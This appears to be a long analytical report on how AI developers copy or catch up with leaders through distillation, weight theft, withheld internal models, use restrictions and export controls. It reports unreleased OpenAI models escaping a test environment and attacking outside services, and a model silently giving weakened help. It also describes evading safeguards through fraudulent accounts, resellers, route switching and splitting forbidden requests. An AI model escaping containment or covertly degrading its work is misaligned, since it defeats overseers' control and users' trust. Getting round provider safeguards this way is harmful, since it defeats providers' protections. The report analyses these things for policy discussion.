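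To estimate the saving, Epoch AI compared the students with models that reached the same scores through more pretraining. Matching the students' scores this way took several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. The size of this difference suggests that single benchmarks are a poor guide, so Epoch AI also looked for cases that covered a wider range of skills. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so a factor of six is an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI also distills its mini models from larger ones. The mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the originals, yet people comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tasks that need a lot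 of factual knowledge.

Epoch AI calls this evidence patchy, but tentatively concludes from it that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold. If it cut compute needs threefold, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had three-tenths.

The benefit of distillation shrinks as the follower gets more compute. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compared distillation in the strict sense with ordinary training and found that, for a fixed teacher, ordinary training always produced better models once the student had enough compute or data. Distillation therefore becomes less useful as a follower approaches its teacher.

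Much of what a student model gains comes from the teacher's written reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained a small Llama model on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from under 1% to 52–55%. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3.4%. Reasoning helped much less on the harder MATH problems, where the model scored 12–16%, compared with 11% for answers alone. The student seems to have learned to write out intermediate steps, which is enough for simple problems, but not the skill that hard ones require. Companies now hide most of their models' reasoning or show only a summary. Training on summaries still helped the student, but less than training on full reasoning.

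### Why distillation may matter less than it did

Reinforcement learning now accounts for much of a frontier model's ability. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful behavior more likely. Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open models including Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that generating these attempts takes up most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and that they have to come from the model being trained rather than another company's model. Distillation therefore saves nothing on what may be the most expensive part of post-training.

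Distillation can still provide a starting point, because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that Chinese developers could get this starting point without American models. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 with no outside examples of reasoning, though this was less efficient. Chinese developers could also pay human experts to write examples, as American companies do. They prefer distillation mainly because it is cheaper. Zyphra also distills other companies' models, so Beren has experience of what distillation can do but also an interest in defending it.

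In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert judged that distillation was having less effect as reinforcement learning grew. He expects it to help most when a developer enters a field where its models are weak, such as research-level physics problems. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Teams that build open training datasets have had trouble using the most capable models as teachers, and have sometimes done better with a smaller one.

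Of the legal or disputed ways of copying, distillation still favors followers the most, because a leader has no stronger outside model to learn from, though it can use its own unreleased models to train the smaller ones it sells. Western followers also use distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that the American company Thinking Machines pretrained its model Inkling independently, then began post-training with data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Sequoia, which invests in AI companies, complains that they may legally learn from Chinese open-weight models but not from GPT or Claude.

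### The accusations of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (Zhipu). In their joint advisory, quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

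The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports allegations against each company, including that Moonshot drew millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models from mid-2025 on, and that Z.ai drew billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distill R1, so these amounts would be large enough to matter. According to the agencies, the companies used fraudulent accounts and resellers that removed identifying data, and switched routes automatically when a provider blocked one. The agencies also say some prompts asked a model to imagine and narrate the reasoning behind an answer it had already given, because providers hide their models' actual reasoning.

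The agencies also wrote that the practice led to "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower costs, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns but did not accuse it of directing them.

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. The ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. In Xinhua's account, the ministry defended distillation in general but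 didn't address what any particular company had done. A Foreign Ministry spokeswoman attributed China's progress to self-reliance in science and technology.

Chinese officials had said something similar in private talks with American officials in Chengdu in July. They called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. NDTV carried this account from Reuters, whose source was a US official.

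An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have a stake in the question, since the American view supports restrictions and the other view protects the developers' reputation.

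The available numbers measure how much data the companies took, but not how much it helped. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot and MiniMax accounted for nearly all of the exchanges. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that those two had obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. By comparison, Olmo 3's post-training examples totaled about 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek held only about 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert thought were too few to noticeably affect its next model. But Anthropic could count only the use it had detected on its own models, and the agencies accused DeepSeek of also distilling models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

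Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. US officials accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5 to build it. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers saw no evidence for this, and that some pointed to the model's own technical innovations. Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have influenced Kimi K3 much. Both accounts could be partly right, because Moonshot may have collected Fable 5's outputs without gaining much from them. The officials also listed 17 other American models that Moonshot had allegedly distilled, some of which were available much earlier.

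Even the US officials who accuse Chinese companies of distilling American models don't describe distillation as a complete substitute for research. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in April that distilled models do not reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said that because Chinese companies distill American models, "they can never get ahead of us," as AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* reported. That would follow only if the companies did nothing but distill, because a distilled model can surpass the original if its developer adds good training of its own. Lambert mentions that Anthropic's smaller Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, probably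 in part because Sonnet had learned from Opus.

A complete cutoff would be the best test of how much distillation matters. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies most, because large technology companies have plenty of their own data. Anthropic, which competes with all six companies, expects a much larger effect. Its *2028* (2026) argues that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in chip controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. But a complete cutoff is unlikely while companies sell access to their best models. The agencies suggested that developers secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, but ordinary customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers.

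### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has them and the software to run them has a working copy of the model. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The difficult part is getting access and moving that much data without anyone noticing.

Stealing a model's weights would save a follower the whole cost of the training run and the research behind it. Unlike distillation, theft copies the model's full ability, and the thief could remove its safeguards or train it further. The weights don't reveal the training data, the failed experiments or the method for building the next model. Theft almost only helps followers, because a leader has little use for a weaker model and anyone can download the best Chinese open-weight models for free.

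The public accusations against Chinese companies mostly concern distillation, and the September advisory was about the outputs of American models, not stolen weights. But in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Mahmood argued that the methods used against American developers tend to escalate, and that in the extreme case they would involve substantial support from China's security services.

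How hard a model's weights are to steal depends on which attackers the developer can keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably stop. The first level covers amateurs, the third covers criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth covers the most capable states when they make the theft a top priority. In a 2026 report, the American think tank IFP recommended that defense and intelligence agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. The recommendation suggests that the industry doesn't yet have a common standard.

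### What changes when AI does the research?

Stolen weights would be worth more if the model could do research, because the thief would get researchers as well as a product. No such theft is publicly known. In the simple model of two developers, a leader with ten times the chips and software that is ten times as efficient does 100 times as much research as the follower. If the follower steals all of the software, the ratio falls to 10, but the follower can't reduce it further without more chips.

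A follower that caught up in software through theft would also fall behind again. By the time it had doubled its software's efficiency, the leader's software would be 5.5 times as efficient as the follower's if the returns parameter r were 0.5, and 512 times as efficient if r were 1. These figures leave out experiments and training time, and they depend on the thief having got the leader's know-how along with the weights. They suggest that a single theft is worth much less than lasting access to a leader's systems, which would let a follower take each new model as it appears.

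Some evidence suggests that AI could make theft easier. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help. In July 2026, according to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters and attacked outside services. Neither case involved stealing weights for a rival, but both show skills that a thief would need. AI also helps defenders. Anthropic reported that, with access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A leader also has the better model for defense. Barry estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind on cyber, so a follower relying on them would probably attack with weaker tools.

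AI could also speed up legal copying, for example by reading everything a rival has published, guessing how the rival's model works and testing those guesses. Coding agents already help with each of these steps in ordinary research, but no published study compares how fast a team reproduces a rival's method with and without them. Anthropic claims that Chinese developers use American models in their own research, but it does not quantify the benefit.

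Faster progress also makes copied knowledge go out of date sooner. In the earlier example, where the follower copies at a fixed delay, the gap doubled when the leader doubled its pace. To keep the gap from growing, the follower would have to copy in half the time. It may find a method faster, but it would still need time for the training run. This is only arithmetic, though, and the shrinking calendar lag of Chinese open-weight models suggests that followers have become faster too, whether by copying or through their own research.

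Finally, departing researchers may know less about discoveries that AI made. If an agent finds an improvement after thousands of experiments, a person on the team may remember the final change but not why it works or what failed before it. There is no evidence of this effect yet, and OpenAI's post-training and safety specialists credited people with all the key ideas behind its latest models. Discoveries made by AI could also be easier to copy. Agents leave their experiments in code and logs, and someone who stole those files would have a fuller record than any employee could remember. A follower with a similar model might not need the files, since its own agents could find the same improvement if it had enough chips to run the experiments.

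## Can a leader keep its best research models to itself?

A follower can use a leader's model without copying or stealing it if the leader sells access. Parker Whitfill, who worked on several of the estimates discussed earlier, uses this point to question whether self-improving AI would secure a leader's position. Suppose OpenAI's GPT-6 builds GPT-7, which builds GPT-8, and OpenAI then sells access to GPT-8. A rival could use GPT-8 to build GPT-9 without paying for the research behind GPT-7 and GPT-8, which Whitfill thinks would put the rival ahead at a much lower cost.

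Whitfill asked how a company could stop its model from helping competitors, either legally or technically. People who replied suggested that the leader could keep its best model for internal use and sell a weaker one, or sell only narrow tools and finished products. It could also limit how much outsiders can run, which would matter if research takes a great deal of AI labor. In June 2026, Anthropic tried to stop its model from helping competitors.

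### What the argument assumes

The rival gets ahead only if OpenAI, the leader, doesn't use GPT-8 for the same purpose. OpenAI would have GPT-8 before its customers, and could be far along in developing GPT-9 by the time the rival started. Selling the model therefore limits OpenAI's head start but doesn't put the rival ahead.

Suppose the leader uses each new model for three months before selling it, and the rival has the same chips, staff and know-how. The rival can take each step three months after the leader. Measured in months of progress at the old pace, the gap is three months if the leader keeps to that pace. If the leader doubles its pace and still waits three months, the gap grows to six. If it also waits six months instead of three, the gap is twelve.

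Equal know-how is a strong assumption. Access to GPT-8 wouldn't reveal how OpenAI built it, just as stolen weights wouldn't, and the rival would still need its own chips for experiments and training. It would need fewer chips for AI labor, though, because a customer's requests run on the seller's hardware, so it could rent more AI researchers than it could run itself.

That labor would be expensive. In October 2026, OpenAI's median researcher used about $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices. A rival with 1,000 researchers who each used that much would pay $2.4 million a day, or almost $900 million a year. A large American company could afford this, but the seller would probably notice such a customer and could cap its use.

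### How far ahead are the internal models?

In 2025, most of the researchers interviewed for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* believed companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones. Secrecy was expensive because a company's valuation depended on investors believing it had the best technology. Tom Davidson of Forethought warned that this could change once internal AI drove most of the research, because a company would then have more reason to keep its best model from rivals.

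Claude Mythos Preview was the first prominent case of a company withholding its best model in 2026. Drafts of Anthropic's announcement that leaked in late March described the model as already trained. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave more than 40 organizations access on April 7 and cited the model's hacking ability as the reason for not releasing it more widely. The general public got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, more than ten weeks after the leak.

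R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) shows that Mythos Preview's lead over the public models of the time varied by skill. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks, Mythos Preview scored 77.8% and the best public model listed, GPT-5.4, scored 57.7%. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Mythos Preview scored 94.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. Programming matters more for AI research, so the science test would have been a poor guide to the advantage Anthropic's own researchers had.

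Anthropic probably had reasons besides danger to limit the release. The leaked drafts described the model as very expensive to serve, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model* (2026), and R&D World argues that Anthropic was also short of chips. A leader can end up with exclusive use of a model because it doesn't yet have the money or chips to offer it to everyone.

By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, "Model 2", which it did not plan to release. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company calling it "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". Staff used both models heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. In Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026), the company described Model 2 as one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release. Model 2's improvement over Mythos 5 was smaller than the earlier jump from Opus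 4.6 to Mythos.

According to The Indian Express, METR later learned of two more unreleased models, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between August and October. This shows that withholding models was more than a one-time precaution over Mythos. The dates don't give the size of the gap between Anthropic's unreleased and public models, because the company was improving its public models during the same months.

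In November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both had unreleased models far more capable than their public ones. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, but some of the models' results are public. Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems.

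Companies also get more out of a given model than their customers do. In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute to run their models as ordinary users have. The number is a casual guess, but companies would keep an advantage of this kind even if they released every model the day they finished it.

### What AI researchers expected

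In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen of them expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use.

A second count in the same paper gives a lower figure. Of the 20 people who clearly addressed whether companies would release models that speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal, 20% expected a public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The first count covers a broader prediction, which may explain the difference.

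The paper also counts the interviews in which each reason came up:

| Reason | Points toward | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the model would help competitors | Keeping it | 12 |
| Compute is scarce and worth more in research | Keeping it | 10 |
| Others could copy or misuse the model | Keeping it | 6 |
| The company needs revenue and investors | Releasing it | 10 |
| Governments would intervene against secrecy | Releasing it | 7 |
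| The company's business model or culture favors openness | Releasing it | 6 |
| Customers have valuable uses the company can't serve itself | Releasing it | 4 |
| Secrets would leak anyway | Releasing it | 3 |

To illustrate the argument about compute, a researcher who had worked at a leading company guessed that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries. If so, a customer would have to pay ten times the cost of the compute to make selling it as attractive as using it.

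The sample was small and not random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through personal contacts or recommendations. They also used Claude to sort the answers behind the second count. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave than for the percentages. One PhD student predicted that companies would train a large model, keep it to themselves, and distill it into cheaper models to sell, which is close to what companies now do.

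### Selling a model but blocking its use for AI research

Anthropic's Fable 5 was the first direct test of Whitfill's question. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only selected partners can use, but Anthropic added classifiers that check each request for forbidden topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists frontier model development as one of these topics, including work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for large training runs, and AI chip design.

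Anthropic's terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the classifiers enforce that ban against those who ignore it. Anthropic's stated reason was safety, as it didn't want to speed up developers whose models posed similar risks but had weaker safeguards. It also had a commercial reason, because it was preparing to sell shares and the ban protected its lead. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, considers both reasons legitimate.

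At first, Fable 5 was designed to give weaker help with such requests without notifying the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers a possible explanation. People often defeat a classifier by trying many versions of a request and building on those that get through, so a visible refusal gives them useful feedback. But silence meant that honest researchers couldn't know whether the help they received had been weakened.

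*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes an immediate backlash. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behavior. Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible within two days, but kept it in place. In its apps, Claude now passes a flagged request to the older Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

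Such restrictions protect a lead only partly. A blocked rival can still use Opus 4.8, and it can use Fable 5 for most ordinary programming and analysis. It might also get help with a forbidden project by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic expected the original safeguard to affect only about 0.03% of traffic. Wider classifiers would block more of the rival's work, but they would also block more of paying customers' work.

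Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai, quoted by Willison (2026), proposed the opposite policy. The company with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, but everyone else could use it for that purpose. Howard argues that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. That doesn't follow, because the second-placed company could use the leader's model to build a better one. The proposal would still give followers the research advantage that Anthropic's policy reserves for Anthropic.

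### What withholding costs

A leader that stops selling its best model loses revenue but frees the chips that served its customers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, half for research and half for customers, and sales pay for 50,000 more each year. If it stops selling and has no other funding, it can immediately use all 100,000 for research but can't buy more. If it keeps selling and adds the new chips to research, it has 100,000 research chips after one year and 150,000 after two. Withholding the model completely therefore gives the company more computing power for research at first, but it later falls behind where it would have been if it had kept selling, unless investors replace the lost revenue or the extra research produces gains quickly.

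Investors might fund a leader that keeps its best models to itself for a while, but they usually want to see sales grow. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that revenue growth is key to raising it. Anthropic had filed to sell shares at a valuation of $965 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). But it told Axios in November that it might hold back releases even at a commercial cost.

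A leader that withholds its best model from general sale can keep some of the revenue by selling a weaker one. Selling the best model to selected customers can preserve more, particularly if access gives them an edge over their competitors. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes access to the strongest models as a new source of advantage for security companies, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Another option under discussion, Business Today reports, is to offer the best models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. A rival could then buy the results but could not use the model for AI research.

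Withholding a model can also reduce a company's regulatory burden. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is often unclear, so a company that uses a model internally for real work may avoid obligations that would apply if it sold the model.

### One company in front, or several

A leader that withholds its best model denies followers only what they can't get from someone else. If that model is three months ahead of the best one that any other company sells, followers can buy the other company's model and lose at most three months. The leader's customers can also switch to the other company's model.

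A company with a larger lead can delay followers longer by withholding its best research models. If the nearest competitor is a year behind, the delay can be up to a year. The leader also gives up less than it would with a small lead, because an older model it releases may still be the best on the market. If faster research widened one company's lead, keeping its models private would become more attractive and could widen the lead further.

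In 2026, Anthropic's competitors seemed close behind. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it expected other companies to release models with similar abilities within six to 18 months. Less than five months later, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached its own "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The companies' tests differ, so Astra may not have caught up with Mythos, but the announcement suggests that exclusive control of such abilities doesn't last long.

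But competition doesn't guarantee that followers can buy the best models. OpenAI also planned to limit Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, so several leading companies can withhold the same ability at once without coordinating. A reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* guessed that Anthropic disclosed its limits on AI research partly to encourage OpenAI and Google to adopt similar ones.

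If all the leading companies kept their best research models to themselves, followers could still use open-weight models. On Raschka's general measure, open-weight models were two to three months behind the best public models in late 2026, so losing access to the American models would set a follower back by about that much at first. The setback could grow if open-weight developers depend on American models, for instance through distillation.

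### Whether governments preserve a lead or blunt it

A government rule tends to preserve a developer's lead if it delays sales of a model but lets the developer use it for research. It weakens the lead if it also restricts internal use or cuts the developer's revenue enough to slow its chip purchases.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explained in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* (2026). The order applied in the United States and abroad, and CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) reports that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. Access returned on July 1.

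The order kept the models from foreign rivals for 19 days, which is short compared with lags of several months. In that time, Anthropic lost sales of its best models, its American competitors had a chance to win its customers, and some of its own staff were supposed to stop using the models. The order was more likely to reduce any lead Anthropic had than to preserve it. A longer ban limited to foreign customers could have the opposite effect, if the company could check nationality without shutting everyone out.

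An executive order issued the same month set up a voluntary framework that lets the government access top models up to 30 days before release, according to an October 2026 article in Lawfare. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Early government access needn't delay a release if officials test the model while the developer prepares to launch it. If it does add 30 days, the developer gets another month of exclusive use, and at twice the old pace of research it would make as much progress in that month as it used to make in two.

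Such a delay helps the American leader against companies that rely on buying its models, but it may not help against a developer with a strong model of its own. A Chinese competitor can also release an open-weight model during the delay and win customers with it.

Company bans on users in China have a longer record, with mixed results. Anthropic has never officially sold Claude there, but developers buy access through resellers for as little as a tenth of the list price, according to The Next Web. A location-based ban depends on knowing who the customer is, and resellers can hide that. At a tenth of the list price, the bill in the earlier example would fall from almost $900 million a year to less than $90 million, if resellers could supply that much.

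Fable 5's classifiers check the request instead, so they work the same way whoever sends it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use the model to speed up their own model development. His assessment seems too strong, given how much AI work the classifiers allow. US officials later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which the model's safeguards were also supposed to prevent. If the accusation is true, Moonshot got past at least one of these safeguards.

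## Could the order among AI companies change?

First place on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) passed from one company to another nine times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every three months, but always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI held first place for about 80% of that period. The first four times another company overtook it, OpenAI regained the lead within three months.

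Eight of the nine changes were small enough that the error ranges of the old and new leaders overlap. The exception came in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 6.6 points above the previous best. Google overtook OpenAI 200 days later with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The count covers only released models, so Anthropic may have been ahead with Claude Mythos Preview two months before Claude Fable 5 put it first on the index.

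According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on that index in February 2026, while OpenAI stayed first on the ECI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were tied on the index by April, before GPT-5.5 put OpenAI 3 points ahead, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026). In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5 nearly 5 points ahead of any other company's best model.

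In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI second that month. Google still leads on some tests. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, its Gemini 4 Argon scored 38.3% on a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, against 30.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 22.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

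### How well does compute predict rank?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five companies were using in December 2025. It measures compute in H100 equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same speed on paper. The table sets those estimates beside the best ECI score of each company's released models:

| Company | Compute, December 2025 (million H100 equivalents) | Best ECI score, end of 2025 | Best ECI score, end of July 2026 |
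|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 155.1 | 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 153.1 | 154.6 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 150.0 | 162.5 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 133.0 | 154.3 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 146.9 | 153.9 |

At the end of 2025, the companies ranked the same by capability as by compute, except that SpaceXAI was ahead of Meta in capability. By the following July, Anthropic had risen from third to first in capability. The others ranked in order of compute, but less than a point separated Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, well within the error ranges.

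The compute estimates are rough. DeepMind's ranges from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100 equivalents because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips. Google owned around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but it rents some to other companies and uses some in its own products. The estimate for Anthropic relies mainly on a memo that its rival OpenAI wrote for investors. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three quarters of OpenAI's, while Anthropic's reported spending on cloud computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's.

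Anthropic has also been catching up in compute. Its compute spending has grown fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that both companies would have more than 5 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 2 gigawatts or less at the start of the year.

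That growth came too late to explain Fable 5. Anthropic had already trained the underlying model by March, with compute much closer to the December figure. Patel estimates that the pretraining run for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI could all have supplied that much power. If Patel is right, they lacked something other than chips for the final run, such as the results of earlier experiments or the judgment to choose the right design and data.

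### Companies that did better or worse than their compute

Meta is the clearest example of a company with a lot of compute but weak models. At the end of 2025, its best model on the ECI was Llama 4 Maverick, which was 22 points behind OpenAI's best and well behind those of DeepSeek and Moonshot, which had far fewer chips. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 152.6, almost 20 points above Maverick. Between the two releases, Meta had spent heavily on hiring researchers for its Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI wrote in an essay published the day before Muse Spark came out that it was too early to judge the results of that hiring. The new researchers may explain the improvement, but Meta also had a year of rivals' releases to learn from.

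In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.6 points of first place, although xAI probably had less compute than any of the other four companies. It got that close partly by training very large models. Epoch AI thinks xAI got less capability from the training compute it used for Grok 3 and Grok 4 than other companies got from the same amount. A year later, xAI's best model was 8.6 points behind the leader.

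Moonshot rose with much less computing power than SpaceXAI. Its Kimi K3 scored 157.3 in July 2026, higher than any model that Google, Meta or SpaceXAI had released by then. Patel estimates that the leading Chinese developers, apart from ByteDance, have no more than 100 to 200 megawatts each. If their chips were as efficient as OpenAI's, that would be less than a third of the computing power SpaceXAI had in December 2025. Moonshot's rise is probably due partly to skilled researchers and partly to copying, perhaps including distillation. It therefore doesn't show that a company with few chips could reach the same level without others ahead of it to copy.

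Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, but warns that the lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI buildout. Many of Anthropic's business customers pay for coding help, and coding is also a large part of AI research, so when Anthropic improved its main product, it also improved its own research tool. A company focused on consumer chatbots would have gained less for its research from the same effort.

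These cases fit a modest version of the claim that inputs decide the order. Among them, no company with far less compute has taken first place, but several with plenty of it have also failed to. The match between compute and capability in the table may overstate how much chips matter by themselves, because companies with good models also find it easier to raise money for chips.

### Serving customers or doing research

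A chip that answers customers' requests can't run experiments at the same time. OpenAI used about half its compute for research and training in 2025 and half for serving its roughly one billion users, after giving research a larger share in 2024. Anthropic has moved in the other direction. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), the share of its compute spending that went to serving paying customers fell from about 44% in the first half of 2025 to 27% in the first half of 2026, when at least 66% went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

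A company can offset a disadvantage in total compute by using a larger share of it for research. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic. If OpenAI used half of its compute for research and Anthropic used two thirds, OpenAI had only about 10% more research compute. The two-thirds share is Anthropic's for 2026, so the real difference at the end of 2025 was probably larger.

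Serving more customers now can pay for more research later. Patel puts the usual cost of compute at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic's revenue at up to $50 million per megawatt. At that revenue and a cost of $12.5 million, a megawatt that serves customers pays for itself and three more, which a company gives up if it uses the megawatt for research instead. As chips become scarce, the same revenue buys less compute, so the company gives up much less future compute by choosing research. SpaceX has rented out capacity for as much as $40 million per megawatt, and at that price the megawatt pays for itself and only a quarter of another.

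Patel expects the leading companies to give customers a shrinking share of their compute, because their managers believe that better AI will eventually earn more than today's sales. Anthropic's figures fit this so far, as it has kept two thirds of its compute spending for research and internal use even though it could not meet all customer demand. Shareholders may object once the sums get larger. The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, gave the example of a company with 20 gigawatts that earns $100 billion per gigawatt. Moving another tenth of its compute to research would cost it $200 billion in sales.

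Demand can also raise a company's costs. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity to keep up with customers, at well above its long-term contract prices, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

### How revenue feeds back into research

*The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, by OpenAI's finance chief (Friar, 2026), describes a loop in which more capable models make better products, which bring in demand and usage that help improve the next models. Friar was promoting OpenAI's strategy, but Anthropic's accounts show how strong the financial part of such a loop can be. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic had roughly $20 million, or about 2% of its revenue, left after the costs of serving and selling. Its research compute cost at least $1.2 billion, and investors paid for nearly all of that. A year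 later, Anthropic had almost $11 billion left after the same costs, while its research compute cost at least $5.9 billion.

Faster research strengthens the loop. At the doubled pace METR estimated, Anthropic has better products to sell sooner. Research also lets existing chips do more work. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, through lower prices and greater efficiency, while the company maintained its profit margins.

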